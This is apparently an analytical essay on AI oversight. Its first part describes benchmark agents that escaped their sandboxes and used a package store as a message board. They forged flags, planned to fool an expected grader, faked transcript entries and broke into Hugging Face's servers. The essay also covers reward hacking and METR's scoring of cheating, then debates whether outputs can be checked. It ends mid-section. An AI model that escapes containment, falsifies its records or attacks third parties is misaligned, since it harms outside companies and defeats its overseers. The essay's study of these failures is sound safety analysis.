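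### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and has to break in through it, then prove it did so by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from inside the protected system. Here U was a passing score, and V was an honest measurement of the model's skill that harmed nobody.

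OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. To contain the agents, it put each one in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and from other agents. Agents could install software from an internal package store, which OpenAI ran so that they would not need to contact outside sites.

| Option OpenAI assumed it had closed | Barrier | What happened |
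|---|---|---|
| Using the internet freely | Network controls | Agents got out through an unknown flaw in the package store |
| Working with other agents | Separate sandboxes | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| Getting the flag some other way | Instructions, with a warning that other methods would fail | Agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task |

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The only way to pass an impossible task is to cheat, so searching harder can only lead to a cheat. Consistent with this, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join those discussions when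 OpenAI let them reason for longer.

### What the agents did

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

On 8 July, agents looking for a way round impossible tasks noticed they could leave notes for one another in the package store. One posted a request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours they could produce the correct flag for any task.

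The agents did not use it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up this check. The agents could have submitted their flags and got a perfect score, but instead they spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected.

One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others tried to alter transcripts or interfere with the grading. Several joined experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the other agents. The agents also found a way to make a transcript show one action while they carried out another. About 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes. The investigators found only small tests, but could not rule out subtler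 fakes.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that somebody had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, and hundreds dropped other projects to help. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it seemed useful to the group. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, and a reader of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted to honour it.

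### Who discovered it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and shut the agents out on 13 July. By then the attack had faded, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know.

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, where agents were still breaking into its systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and sent Hugging Face a list of them to cancel. Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on that list, which is how OpenAI made the connection (Willison, 2026, *Now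 we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' role on 21 July.

### What the agents wanted

The three organisations disagree about the motive. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar view, inferring that the agents expected the site to hold reference solutions, according to a later timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and hoped to find clues in records of earlier ExploitGym runs.

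Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems the best of the three, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers. OpenAI's own figure of 93% also supports their explanation, since an agent that believes its task has no solution gains little by trying to steal one.

The motive affects how easily anyone could have foreseen the attack. A designer might guess that an agent would look for an answer key, and could find out where copies were stored. They would be much less likely to guess that hundreds of agents would break into an uninvolved company for hints about a check that nobody was running. On any of these accounts, the harm to Hugging Face was incidental. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its timeline, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". U gave no weight to Hugging Face's security, so the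 agents had no reason to protect it when it was an obstacle to passing.

### Was it a failure to foresee?

There is good evidence that OpenAI did not foresee what the agents would do. It had planned for agents working alone, and says that their unexpected coordination helped defeat its controls. Even the package store's developer did not know about the flaw that let the agents out. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

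But almost every part of it had happened before at OpenAI:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store. An internal team noticed at around that time.
- On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store.
- On 27 June, security staff traced unusual network activity to the test and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
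- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the route they had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

In May, agents in unrelated training had even used exposed Hugging Face logins. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That is a failure to pass on information OpenAI already had, rather than a failure to imagine something.

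People outside OpenAI had also predicted this kind of attack. Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. OpenAI has since adopted ordinary remedies, restricting network access and adding monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

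Both explanations are partly true because they concern different levels of detail. People foresaw that capable agents might cheat, escape and attack other systems, but not which flaw these agents would exploit, that they would recruit other agents, or why they would choose Hugging Face. Preventing the attack required only the general prediction, since a sandbox with no path to the internet would have stopped the agents whatever they wanted from Hugging Face.

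The events of early July are better evidence of how hard it is to list an agent's options. By then OpenAI knew that agents had escaped through the package store, and it had closed that route. Less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again by another route. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. OpenAI's staff knew what kind of thing could go wrong, but that did not enable them to find every way it could happen.

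The break-in is not a clean example of an unforeseen maximum in the formal sense, because it was not the option with the highest U. Submitting the flags the agents already had would have scored perfectly. The agents expected a check on how they got the flag because they had read about one in the benchmark's paper, so this cheat had apparently been foreseen, but OpenAI left the check out. The agents were wrong about their own objective and did much more damage than a perfect score required. Even a designer who had correctly worked out the highest-scoring option would not have predicted the attack.

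Nobody was reviewing the agents' actions before they took effect, so the case does not show that output inspection fails either. The actions were not hard to recognise as wrong, and the agents themselves recognised it. OpenAI later ran the automatic review it offers customers on some of the transcripts, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That test was preliminary, the company that ran it had the most to gain from the result, and the agents had not been trying to get past a reviewer. The faked entries in the transcripts are more worrying for inspection, because it depends on an accurate record of what an agent did.

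### Official inquiries

TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and put 16 questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more openness. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used it.

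California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

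Showing that the attack was predictable would help Bonta win his case, just as OpenAI benefits if people see it as unprecedented. His most useful evidence may be an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The complaint alleges that an agent in training escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but nobody stopped the training for another two hours. If that is accurate, the agent had found a route that the new barriers did not block, and the delay was an ordinary failure to act on an alarm.

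OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. Wijk and colleagues offer some support for this. They mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and cite a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests.

None of these inquiries has established how the agents came to behave this way, and the only account of their training so far is OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose. In late July, just before those terms were settled, METR had called for independent investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and it thought these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

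### Reward hacking in training

OpenAI says that reward hacking (scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend) occurs in all current frontier language models. Its review of the models behind the break-in found that they had often been rewarded for it.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The task allowed it only to give the original inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, on a site with no setting for it. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time directly. This second task looks much like an impossible ExploitGym task, because the tools OpenAI provided could not do what the task required.

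Each reward made similar behaviour more likely. In one training run, agents probed systems outside their task more often over time, and serious unauthorised communication between agents also became more frequent. Agents had earned rewards in training for getting past broken tasks, which helps to explain why they kept trying to pass the test when a human candidate might have reported that the task was broken.

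The behaviour also depended on the setting. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its coding product, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by more than 99%. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but the result is reassuring for customers. It also means that someone who had watched the models only in the product would have had little warning of what they did in the test.

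### What cheating does to measurement

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day agents took control of OpenAI's package store. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the tasks the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It extracted hidden code containing the expected answer in one task, and in others it used its trial submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

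METR therefore had to decide how to score the cheating, and the choice changed the result more than twentyfold.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts where it cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit exceeds five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model for a different skill from the one METR set out to measure. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model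 cheats.

To judge Sol's abilities, METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. But undetected cheating could have inflated those scores too.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misconduct, because it might have learned to avoid detection. From a lower count of detected cheating alone, METR could not tell whether a model cheats less or hides its cheating better.

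## Whether checking is easier than producing

In 2022, three AI safety researchers began arguing about whether people can judge an optimiser's output by looking at it, which the Hugging Face break-in did not test. Yudkowsky thought people could not judge the output of a powerful AI. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thought checking was usually much easier than producing. John Wentworth replied that this was true mainly of problems people had picked because they were easy to check.

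### Yudkowsky's case against inspection

In the version of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky says that an AI's output has its real effects only after passing through a huge world that people only partly understand. He concludes that people cannot tell by inspecting the output whether its consequences will be good.

He also argues that checking cannot rescue the most important uses of AI. He expects that some developer will sooner or later build an AI that kills everyone, so a safe AI would have to do something powerful enough to prevent this, which he calls a pivotal act. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he says this slightly overstates the power required. The argument runs as follows:

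1. People cannot carry out a pivotal act today, or they could go and do it without the AI.
2. The AI's plan must therefore rely on something people don't know, if only the fact that these actions lead to the result they want.
3. People who lack that knowledge cannot use their own understanding of the world to work out everything else the plan would do.

He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to matter and safe to use only after people have checked it.

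The argument assumes that people who don't know something before seeing the plan still won't know it afterwards. At first, Krenn did not believe the computer's design for entangling light would work, but a mathematical analysis showed that it should. But a plan to destroy every GPU would have far more side effects than an optical experiment.

Yudkowsky also argues that nobody could guarantee they had understood all the effects of a plan by someone who was trying to fool them, even if that person was no cleverer than they were. That seems true, but people hire and trade with strangers all the time, because they rarely need to know all the effects of what a stranger does. They need to rule out the worst ones, and they can usually recover from a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks they could not recover from a mistake with a powerful enough AI.

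### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that powerful AI could well disempower humanity permanently. But he calls the claim that people couldn't check its plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. Asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to have one. He also said that it is easier to test a quantum computer than to build one, and easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known facts than to invent it.

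He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that an AI could make the world safer through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research or demonstrating convincingly that other systems are dangerous. If he is right, no single output needs to exceed what people could have produced with more time, and people can check each contribution separately.

Christiano later added that people can refuse work they can't judge. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one 6.0000001 inches tall. Confirming the height would take very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

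Sending work back is less safe if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer accepts 1% of bad answers and that its mistakes are independent. If the producer submits a hundred different bad answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is accepted, and with a thousand it is almost certain. Refusing an answer therefore helps if the producer responds by making the work clearer, but not if it tries variations until one passes. The reviewer could treat repeated bad answers as a reason to stop asking. The number of attempts would not matter with a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong answer.

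Christiano says that this point, like most of the disagreements he lists, is not part of his main hopes for making AI safe.

### Wentworth's rejoinder

The intuition that checking is easier has a formal counterpart in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly, and NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Is there a route through these addresses that takes less than five hours?" is in NP, because a dispatcher can check a proposed route by adding up the driving times. Nobody knows a quick way to find such a route for every set of addresses. Most computer scientists believe that there isn't one, and therefore that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

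Wentworth points out that NP contains, by definition, only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore gives no reason to think that checking is easy outside NP. He thinks most practical problems lie outside it, and gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves his own long-term values. A commenter objected that this problem is vague rather than hard to compute, so complexity theory does not apply to it. The commenter seems right, but the objection hardly helps Christiano, because people still can't check an answer if nobody can state what the test is.

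Everyday experience may mislead people in the same way. Work that is easy to check is easy to outsource and sell, so it makes up much of the work people see others do for them. Wentworth thinks most objects in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a desk and chair may put his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, and when his neck hurts hours later, he has to work out why.

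He thinks much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for. Someone who can't program can see whether a program runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand it or modify it later. He also argues that if people's survival depends on an AI having one property they can't check, being able to check all the others doesn't help.

The two men are partly answering different questions. Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even if checking is hard. An engineer may find it far easier to review a bridge design than to produce one, and still miss a fault that makes the bridge collapse. Whether people should act on an AI's plan depends on how often they would miss a fatal fault, and they can't work that out from the comparison.

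### One flaw and no flaws

A single example proves that a plan has a flaw, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible flaw.

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which the method fails. Finding that map was hard, but anyone could check it. (The theorem is true, and others proved it in 1976.)

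Software works similarly. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but someone who finds one can prove it by breaking in. Christiano thinks this is the comparison that matters, because people will use AI systems to look for flaws in the work of other AI systems. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could easily recognise the tricks once somebody pointed them out.

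Wentworth replied that people would mostly be unaware of flaws they could not recognise even when shown them, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence against such flaws. Christiano answered that flaws vary in how hard they are to recognise, so one can look for those that take an expert one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm and see how common they are. That seems a fair test, but apparently neither man has run it.

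Even if people can confirm every reported flaw, they still don't know whether any remain. Another commenter described a loop in which an AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another. When the reports stop, either the work is sound or the AI can't find the remaining flaws. The ring attack on KataGo shows how long a simple flaw can go unnoticed.

The distinction also appears in complexity theory. A fast route proves that one exists, but nobody knows of a short proof, for every set of addresses, that no faster route exists. Questions about plans in a contest can be harder still. To show that a chess move wins, one has to show that every reply has a good answer, that every reply to that answer has one too, and so on. This is why a grandmaster can't confirm the first move of a 549-move win by looking at it. Whether an AI's proposal is the first step of a plan to seize power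 is probably more like the chess question than the route question.

### What nobody can decide for every program

For some questions, no method of checking works in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this correctly for every program. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

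Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have. For example, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program ever outputs the number 7 or always sorts a list properly.

Wentworth gives the halting problem as a case where producing is easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that stops, but there is no method for checking whether a program stops that works for every program.

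Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first and then harms people if the first ever stops. A method that could always tell whether a program will harm people would also reveal whether the first program stops. No method can do that for every program, so no method can detect harm in every program.

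The proof is correct, but it gives less reason for pessimism than the title suggests, because nobody has to approve every program that stops. A checker is sound if it never accepts a bad answer, even if it rejects good ones. A program that has no loops and never calls itself always stops, so a checker that accepted only such programs would be sound, though it would reject most useful programs that stop. Better checkers also accept loops that come with a proof that they end. Christiano's advice applies here too. If he asks for a program that stops and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, nobody can be certain whether it will stop, but he can ask for a different one.

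The producer can also make checking easier by supplying evidence. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the factors, a computer can confirm this quickly.

These results rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but leave open how many useful programs come with a proof of safety that people can check. A designer who refuses to run anything without such a proof loses the programs that are safe but too hard to prove safe. Nobody knows how large that loss would be for a powerful AI.

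### Testing an air conditioner

Wentworth and Christiano also argued about portable air conditioners. A model with one hose draws air from the room, uses it to carry heat away and blows it out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks in to replace it. A model with two hoses draws that air from outside, so less warm air leaks in. Wentworth thought single-hose models were so inefficient that people would not buy them if they understood the problem. He used them as an example of a serious fault that competition does not fix because most buyers never notice it.

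Christiano estimated the share of the cooling that a single-hose model wastes as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) ÷ (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

Each unit of air that leaves takes out heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures, and the air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. If it is 85°F outside and 70°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the machine wastes 15/60, or 25%.

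Wentworth decided to build a second hose out of cardboard and measure the difference it made. In *Preregistration* (johnswentworth, 2022), he published his plan to measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside, with one hose and with two. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (Wentworth, 2022) reported that both men's predictions were wrong. With the fan on high, the room was 10.4°C cooler than outdoors with one hose and 12.3°C cooler with two.

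| Prediction or measure | Advantage of two hoses |
|---|---|
| Wentworth's prediction | At least 50%, most likely about 100% |
| Christiano's prediction | 33–43% |
| Measured against the air outside, as planned | 10% on low fan, 19% on high |
| Measured against the room with the machine off | About 100% on high fan |
| The same, allowing for a cooler evening | About 30% on low fan, 60% on high |

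The planned measure overstated how much the air conditioner cooled the room. Even with the machine off, the room was 7.3°C cooler than outdoors, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool or the building warmed up slowly. Wentworth therefore compared the room with its temperature when the machine was off, and found that two hoses cooled it about twice as much as one. Commenters then noticed that it had been cooler outside during the test with the machine off, and correcting for this reduces the advantage of two hoses. One added that a building's temperature takes about a day to settle, so each test should have run longer than that.

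Wentworth still thought buyers were making a mistake, because a second hose would add at most $20 to a machine costing $300 to $500. He acknowledged that he had replaced his planned analysis with one that supported his view, and that this was a reason for suspicion.

Christiano said the experiment hardly changed his estimate that a single hose wastes 25% to 30%. He had made two errors that cancelled out. He had assumed the exhaust was hotter than it was, and he had overlooked a point about air leakage, raised by a commenter, that roughly halved the loss. After more discussion, mostly about humidity, he moved to 35% to 40%. That would mean two hoses cool 54% to 67% more, not far from the corrected measurement on high fan.

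The episode partly supports both Wentworth and Christiano. Two careful people with a simple machine, a formula and a set of thermometers still disagreed about how good the machine was, as Wentworth would expect. But when the commenter pointed out the leakage, Christiano, who had not thought of it, saw that it mattered. He thinks this is typical and expects to miss many points about AI that will seem obvious once somebody mentions them.

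The argument was also about what a good air conditioner is supposed to do, which better thermometers would not have settled. According to *Preregistration*, the official American efficiency rating gives 80% of its weight to conditions in which it is only 1.6°C warmer outside than inside, where a single hose does little harm. Some commenters thought that buyers were right to choose the cheaper machine anyway, since it had made the room comfortable. One found that only three of the 694 models at a large Dutch shop had two hoses. A single hose may be a sensible choice in a country where people need cooling for a few days a year.

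### Loose scoring programs

Mathematics should be the best case for checking, because mathematicians can often state exactly what they want. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write programs, scores the results automatically and keeps changing the programs that score best. In 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported trying it on 67 problems. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several.

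Tao also described AlphaEvolve as very good at exploiting mistakes in the scoring programs. One problem asked for a polygon in which each corner is equally far from four others. Computers usually round numbers, so the scoring program counted two distances as equal if they were very close. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot. With two tight clusters of four corners each, for example, every corner in one cluster is almost equally far from all four corners in the other. The scoring program would accept this arrangement even though it doesn't solve the problem.

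This is an unforeseen maximum, and Tao's team could recognise it at a glance. They could then correct the scoring by using exact arithmetic or assuming the worst about any rounding error. Tao said it took considerable human effort to design a scoring program that AlphaEvolve could not exploit. The team was looking for exploits and knew what a real solution would look like. If the output had been a large program instead of a set of points, the exploit might have been much harder to spot.

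### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker leaves much less room for such tricks. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in full detail. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel has no bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof. Programmers keep it small so that other people can examine it for bugs. Lean can also list any unproved assumptions a proof relies on.

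Lean rejects every false proof, no matter who wrote it or why, and however many a dishonest or superhuman author tries. Nobody has to list the proofs an AI might produce or understand the one it chose. Output inspection would need to achieve the same in general.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI provided a large test of how far this works in practice by releasing 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

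Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that not every manuscript has a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions by late November.

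Errors appeared almost at once. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign, the kind of mistake that a tired reader can miss but Lean catches. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably much higher, since nobody could have checked all the rest so quickly.

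Reading the manuscripts is slow and often unpleasant. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee also consulted ChatGPT, which called one of the best-known results a serious hallucination, but a chatbot's opinion is not a sound check either. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the texts were AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that the papers he had looked at were better than that at citing other authors.

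Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae, he is mainly worried about the majority that have not been formalised, where he expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Michael Douglas of Harvard was more enthusiastic and said the release began a new era for mathematics.

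The release supports Christiano's comparison only where somebody has written a Lean proof. For those results, a computer can check a proof that no human has understood. The other results depend on human readers, who may need months to check an argument that the model produced in hours. An earlier result from OpenAI suggests that an AI can do much of the translation into Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model spent about 88 hours on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, about a fifth as long. This is the company's own account of one case.

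### Writing the specification

Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. People still have to decide whether that statement, the specification, is the one they meant. Suppose someone wants a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and asks for natural numbers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ = c³. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 is a correct answer. The checker accepts it, but it isn't a counterexample, because the theorem is about positive numbers and the person forgot to require them.

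Other mistakes are harder to see because a statement can look right to a mathematician but mean something slightly different in Lean. In Lean's standard mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. An AI that searches for anything Lean will accept may find such a gap before anyone else does, just as AlphaEvolve found the rounding. According to Mint, mathematicians still need to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally checked result.

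Checking the statement of a theorem is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and its proof takes more than a hundred pages. Mathematicians also share most of their definitions, so many people can examine the same statement. Checking takes more work when a statement relies on many specialised definitions, because somebody has to check each one.

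Choosing the question is also a job for people, or should be. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the release, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, Lean could confirm that the model had proved the statements it chose, but not that anyone had a reason to want them proved.

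Outside mathematics, writing the specification can be most of the work. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app. He could in principle demand a formal proof that the code does what he wants, but he thinks describing what he wants in formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also may not know what he wants precisely enough to describe it at all.

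The parcel firm could have a sound checker that guarantees each route visits all twenty addresses, keeps to the speed limits and uses only roads the map marks as open to vans. The checker would still accept a route through the ambulance lane until somebody who knew about the lane corrected the map or added a rule about hospitals.

A route planner's specification is probably missing only a few rules, and the firm can add them as it discovers them. The specification for an AI that acts in the wider world would have to define harm. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes such a definition, but nobody has written one that a computer could apply to, for example, a plan to reorganise a country's power supply.

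One alternative is to check an informal argument the way a formal proof is checked, by breaking it into small steps and having people check each one separately. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that formal proof is a poor model for this. A line of a formal proof is either valid or not, whatever the rest contains. To judge an informal argument, a reader often has to learn how its author uses words and which comparisons the author relies on, and no single step contains enough information to teach the reader this. If this is right, somebody has to read the whole argument and judge it without a sound checker.

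## Human judges, alone and with AI help

Where nobody has a sound checker, a person has to read the AI's output and decide whether it is good. Any judge makes mistakes. These are mostly due to chance if the author isn't trying to please her, but a system rewarded for her approval produces more of whatever she approves, including work she approves by mistake.

The judge's approval is now the objective, U, while V is still what the judge really wants. Suppose the parcel firm stops scoring routes by driving time and asks the dispatcher to rate them. It could generate a hundred routes each morning and use the one she rates highest. It could also train the planner on her ratings, so that it produces highly rated routes more often. Developers of language models do both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns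 to predict which output they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### Choosing the most approved output

In the simplest case, imperfect judgement still helps. Suppose approval and true value are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Then

V = rU + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z stands for everything that affects the true value but has no connection with approval. Z averages zero. The firm picks the output with the highest U among N candidates, and since this choice depends only on U, the winner's Z still averages zero. Its expected true value is therefore r times its expected approval. A perfect judge has r = 1, so an imperfect judge gets r times the gain of a perfect one.

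The most approved of 100 routes is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in approval. If the dispatcher's r is 0.5, the chosen route is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a random one. This is a useful improvement, although on average it is only half as large as it looks to her.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove this result in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* and confirm it by simulation. With 4,096 candidates, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of a perfect judge's gain. Such a judge can catch up by looking at more candidates, but by the formula, it needs nearly 600 to match a perfect judge choosing from 10.

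The formula describes an average, and in the dispatcher's case the chosen route still has about an 8% chance of being worse than a typical one. The normal distribution also doesn't account for a rare route that looks excellent but blocks an ambulance. The formula therefore supports using imperfect judges to improve ordinary quality, but gives little reason to trust them to exclude disasters.

Correlation is also a poor guide to how much a judge helps when the scores are not normally distributed. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, which involved writing small programs to reproduce a hidden program's results, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect judge's gain with 4,096 candidates. But when language models judged real programming solutions, a correlation of about 0.12 was enough for 74% of the gain with 32 candidates. The gain depends on how well the judge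 ranks the outputs it scores highest, because the selected output always comes from among those. A judge can be good at this and bad at comparing mediocre outputs, or the reverse.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how errors can erase the whole gain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write approval as true value plus an error, U = V + X. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution.

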